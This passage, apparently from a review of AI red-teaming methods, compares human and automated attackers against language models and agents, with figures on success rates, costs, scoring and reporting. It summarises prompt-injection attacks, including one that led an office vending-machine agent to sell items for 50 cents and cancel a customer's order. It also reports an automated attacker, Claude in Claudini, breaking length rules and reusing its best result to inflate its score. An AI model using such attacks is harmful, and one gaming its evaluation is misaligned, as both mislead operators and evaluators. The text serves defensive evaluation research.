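How well the older methods worked also depended on how they were tested. The earlier version of *Claudini* reported that existing methods succeeded against the safeguard at most 10% of the time, and the agent's 40%. An appendix to the update still gives 40% for a method listed at 75% in the main table. The new figures therefore probably reflect a change in the evaluation, such as more computing per attack, rather than better algorithms. A developer who tested this safeguard with published attacks could have reported a success rate of 10% or nearly 50%, depending on the set-up.

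### Programs and people on the same targets

In the 2025 competition run by Nasr and colleagues, human attackers together broke every shared scenario, while one search program broke 69%. Newer programs do better. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against many defending models at once. As the defenders learned to resist its attacks, it had to find new ones. The attacker doesn't need the target's parameters, but it sometimes sees the target's full reasoning and tool calls, which an outsider usually can't.

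OpenAI took scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, removed the human-written attacks and had programs write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average with a single attack, even without access to the target, and GPT-Red did much better. But the average attack in an open contest is an easy standard to meet. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try.

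GPT-Red also worked outside the laboratory, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) used experts instead of a crowd to test a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it, because models are less likely to obey instructions in pictures. Seven experienced red-teamers spent 144 hours on AgentDojo's banking tasks, costing about $20,000. Two programs also ran attacks. One was trained to write short additions to a fixed attack, and the other searched for whole attack templates. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one attack worked.

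| Model | People, no defence | People and programs, no defence | People, with defence | People and programs, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6% | 83.3% | 21.4% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 11.9% | 11.9% |

Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing the human and pooled figures, because people attempted 42 cases and the pooled results supposedly cover 45. But the pooled percentages for these four models give whole numbers of cases only if the total is 42, so the comparison is probably sound.

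On undefended GPT-5.4 mini, the programs succeeded in 15 of the 22 cases where the experts had failed. On the two most resistant models, they added nothing to what people had found. That comparison favoured the human attackers, because the researchers only replayed attacks that the programs had developed against other models. Still, a tester using only one kind of attacker could have missed a lot, and which kind was more useful depended on the model.

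A fixed test would have missed more. Seven fixed templates never succeeded against undefended Opus 4.7 on a broader set of AgentDojo tasks. An AI agent had helped find those templates, so automating the design of attacks didn't help much once the researchers stopped changing the templates.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. If participants chose their own approach, the more skilled ones may have been more likely to automate, which would exaggerate automation's advantage.

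Automated attackers are cheaper per attempt than experts. The seven experts submitted 2,894 attacks, which works out at about $7 each, or $52 for each of the 386 that worked on at least one model. *AMT-X* (2026), an automated multi-turn attacker, cost less than seven cents per attack, most of it for queries to the target. But a strong automated attacker can be expensive to build. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for some of its largest post-training runs, an amount few outside testers could afford.

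### Costs that remain

Once a good simulated environment exists, attacks on agents can be quick to find. In the customer-relations part of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an automated attacker typically needed two to five rounds. Environments are also becoming easier to build. OpenAI converted its existing training tasks into attack scenarios, and *AutoRedClaw* (2026) uses a language model to generate them. Somebody still has to check that the simulation resembles the real system, as the DARPA intrusion data showed.

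Scoring becomes harder as attackers improve, because a program that searches for high scores will also find mistakes in the scoring. In *AutoRISE* (2026), for example, an agent repeatedly rewrites an attack program and keeps or discards each change based on a score from three automatic judges. If all three judges shared an error that raised the score, the agent would keep changes that exploited it, even if the attack had not improved.

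Automated attackers can raise their scores without finding better attacks. In one *Claudini* run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began using attack strings longer than the rules allowed and restarting from its previous best result. This greatly improved its training score but not its results on new requests. In OpenAI's experiments, one target was told never to produce emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. People can easily spot such errors, but they have to be paid to review the results.

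People checking dangerous subjects need specialist knowledge. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI had two specialists review each of 180 technical requests, and they partly disagreed about those on chemistry and explosives. Red-teamers without that specialist training then labelled the sample of answers used to check the automatic judge. FAR.AI did not directly test whether the answers were accurate or would help an attacker, and running more automated jailbreaks would not test that either.

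Specialists also know what to ask for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compared the instructions given to human and AI red-teamers. The instructions for people drew on their knowledge of a field, while those for agents tended to target harm in general. Some of the agent instructions said to act as an expert but barely explained what that meant.

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less practice with long conversations, images and jailbreaks than with other attacks. Jailbreaks are harder to score automatically than prompt injections. OpenAI doesn't give this as the reason, but one would expect this pattern if the difficulty of scoring still influences which threats get attention.

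Some attacks are hard to test even with an automated attacker. Suppose an attacker divides a project among 20 accounts over three months. A program could write all the messages in minutes, but the test also requires the provider's account-monitoring system and realistic traffic from innocent users, which outsiders don't have. It may also have to run for the full three months if the result depends on when staff notice something odd. For threats such as loss of control, researchers haven't agreed on what counts as failing the test. An automated attacker can't supply that definition, because it needs a score based on one to improve.

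### When a standard attacker becomes a target

Developers can also train models on a strong automated attacker's attacks, but this makes later tests with that attacker harder to interpret. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and then tested it with GPT-Red, whose success rate in the Arena scenarios was below 4%. Part of that robustness may be specific to the kinds of attack GPT-Red generates. The model R2D2, which was trained against GCG, remained vulnerable to PAIR because part of its robustness was specific to GCG.

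OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also kept back one dataset from each area and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test. Because OpenAI chose strong attacks for these tests, the results don't show how often ordinary attacks succeed, but they reveal weaknesses that the figure of under 4% would not show on its own.

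OpenAI also replayed human attacks from the Arena and found no real successes against GPT-5.6. On Gray Swan's newer collection of human attacks, attackers had a 20% chance of success within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. Retries explain some of the difference, and Gray Swan had kept only attacks that worked on many models. Even so, the lack of successes with last year's attacks was a poor guide to how well this year's would work.

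A developer can overfit to a standard attacker without training on it. Suppose an engineer makes ten versions of a defence, each with a true attack success rate of 10%, and tests each on 100 independent scenarios. The lowest of the ten measured rates will average between 5% and 6%. If the engineer releases that version and publishes its score, the published rate will be, on average, just over half the true rate. Testing the chosen version on new scenarios would remove this bias but would not reveal weaknesses that the standard attacker doesn't test for.

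Turning an attacker's output into a fixed set of tests makes tuning even easier. *AutoRedClaw* generated attacks automatically, then extracted a fixed benchmark from them to compare agents on equal terms. The comparison is useful, but developers can train against those cases like any others.

Knowing why an attack works would help developers make repairs that last. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) points out that most automated attackers save what worked without recording the conditions that made it work. Its system instead saves explanations that later evidence can refute.

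### Better reporting and what it costs

The cheapest improvement is to publish the attacker's budget and level of access beside every success rate. Testers usually have this information already. *TRACE* (2026) combines effort and success in one number, the expected cost of a successful jailbreak:

*ĉ* = *b̄* / ASR,

where *b̄* is the attacker's average effort per request and ASR is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. Suppose an attacker uses ten queries per request against an undefended model and succeeds half the time, so each success costs 20 queries. With a defence, the attacker uses 40 queries per request and succeeds 10% of the time, which comes to 400 per success. The defence has made jailbreaks 20 times as expensive. The formula gives no finite answer if every attack fails, and an average can hide a few requests that are very easy to jailbreak.

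Testers can avoid part of that problem by showing how success rises with effort. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures the time to the first jailbreak and plots the chance of finding one within a given budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) similarly counts a hacking challenge as solved at a given budget only if the agent spent no more than that. Success on these challenges rose steadily with spending, so a single percentage would mostly have reflected the budget at which the researchers stopped. A tester who logs every attempt can draw such a curve at no extra cost, up to the largest budget tried. Running 200 attempts instead of 15 could cost 13 times as much.

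A held-out attacker, which the developer has never trained or tuned against, costs more. One may not be enough, since *RedEvoAgent* (2026) found that no single attack tool succeeded against every combination of model and agent software it tested. The attacker also stops being held out once the developer uses its results to improve the defence. Developers would therefore need new attackers for each major release, and a small expert exercise would cost $20,000 each time at the price Zhang and colleagues paid. Rerunning an automated research loop from the start is cheaper, and it is a better test than replaying the loop's old attacks, though the new search may repeat the same ideas.

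Companies can also let outsiders attack the defended system. In the tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of filters against universal jailbreaks, red-teamers received access to the defended model and reported how long they spent developing each attack. The researchers classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of eight target questions. An answer counted only if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. This method measures both how useful the answers are and how much human effort the attack took, although the times are self-reported. The company takes on much the same costs as with a bug bounty and must also decide how much to publish. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report and offers the full version to governments, developers and established security researchers.

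Finally, developers could state which threats they did not test, as only about a third of the benchmarks reviewed earlier do. A useful statement would be specific, for example that nobody tested conversations longer than ten messages, attackers with several accounts, or people trained in biology. Writing it takes very little effort, but it gives critics a list of omissions and may help attackers decide where to look. A company worried about this could publish the general categories and give the details to a regulator or an outside auditor.
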